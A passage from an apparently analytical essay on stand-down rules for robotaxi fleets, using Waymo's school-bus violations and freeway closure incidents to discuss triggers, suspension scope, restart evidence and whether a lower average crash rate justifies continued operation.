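The military scheme covers the decision to operate, while the individual nominated under the Automated Vehicles Act is responsible for information. A robotaxi company could use both arrangements.

### What a stand-down rule would specify

Under a stand-down rule, a company commits in advance to stopping some or all of its operations after certain events. Before anyone knows how much a particular stop will cost, the company has to decide which events trigger a stop, which operations stop, and what evidence is required to restart them.

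A simple rule would be to stop a fleet after three school-bus violations in 30 days. Waymo's 12 citations fell within 51 days, or about one every four days, so this rule would probably have stopped its cars in early October, before NHTSA opened its investigation. A fleet that averaged one violation every 90 days would have about a 0.5% chance of being stopped in any given 30 days.

But if that fleet grew tenfold without driving any worse, its chance would rise to about 65%. The trigger therefore has to count violations per bus encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many buses its vehicles had encountered. A second trigger, such as a single violation with a child in the road, should apply regardless of the fleet's size.

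The scope of a suspension should match the danger. Austin asked Waymo to suspend service only during school-run hours, which would be about 12% of the week if they took up four hours of each school day. Koopman suggests that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid school buses.

Restricting a system only in certain conditions may not be enough. In April 2026, Waymo tightened its cars' weather limits and updated their maps after discovering that the cars could drive into standing water. A month later, it had to suspend all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars entering flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

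On freeways, the company has to take the first step before a committee could act, because cars in a fleet run the same software and can repeat each other's mistakes. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day in May, and three cars shared one in November. When one car enters a closure, the company should block that stretch of road for all the others within minutes.

Evidence for a restart has to show how the cars behave, whatever caused the violations. Suppose a fleet meets 100 stopped school buses a day and wrongly passes one in 300. By the 3/n rule, 900 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the fix had reduced the rate. The fleet could complete these in nine school days with safety drivers on board. Showing that the rate had fallen below one in 3,000 would take 9,000 encounters, or 90 school days. A company could reasonably restart after the first test and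 keep the trigger strict until the fleet passed the second. If the Austin citation of 1 December was for a violation after 17 November, as the district's account suggests, Waymo's fix would have failed the first test.

| | School buses | Freeway roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A violation with a child in the road, or a rate above an agreed limit | Any driverless car entering a closed lane |
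| Scope | Driverless cars at school-run hours | That stretch of road at once; all freeways if it happens at a second site |
| Evidence for restart | 900 supervised encounters without a violation, and tests of the remote agents | Supervised runs through closures that an outsider has laid out, at night and with some signs missing |
| Who approves the restart | The state regulator, after hearing from the school district | The state regulator, after hearing from the highway agency and police |

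California's ban has a clear scope but a vague test for ending it. Waymo must show "effective corrective actions", including that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The vague test lets the DMV adapt to whatever Waymo finds, but Waymo cannot know how much evidence is enough, and outsiders will not be able to tell whether it met the standard. The DMV should publish a numerical standard, even if it later has to change it.

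### Should a safer fleet keep running?

When reporters asked Waymo about the school buses, it pointed to its lower overall rate of injury crashes. A reader who replied to Koopman's essay argued more directly that if automated cars save many lives overall but do worse in a few rare situations, the trade may be worth making.

Rough numbers support this argument in Austin. Suppose Waymo had stopped driving during school-run hours for 15 weeks, moving 20,000 miles a week to human drivers. At the rates Waymo publishes for all its cities, those 300,000 miles would have led to roughly one extra injury crash. School transport officials estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses more than 40 million times a year. Those passes kill a few children each year. If Waymo's violations were equally dangerous, 20 of them would carry about a 1 in 500,000 chance of killing a child.

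But Waymo did not know in November 2025 that its violations were equally dangerous. It had found one cause but not the others. Koopman roughly estimates that its cars broke the school bus law perhaps ten times as often as human drivers did. The violations also endangered children, who gain little from somebody else's safer taxi ride.

Waymo also had options besides driving as usual or leaving the trips to human drivers. Using safety drivers during school-run hours would have kept most of the benefit of the automated cars, at a cost in wages that Waymo could afford. Requiring the cars to stay stopped until a bus had folded its stop arms would also have kept most of the benefit. A good overall record is a reason not to shut down the whole fleet, but a company should still take cheap precautions against a fault it knows about.

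Another reason to be strict is that a company would have little incentive to prove that a repair worked if a low average rate of harm always entitled it to keep operating. Its fleet could then build up dangerous faults for years, as long as each one was rare.

The argument from the average also fails on freeways, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers does not cover them. California was right to stop the cars there. The three cars near Burlingame hit nobody, but a construction worker on foot would have had little chance of getting out of the way.
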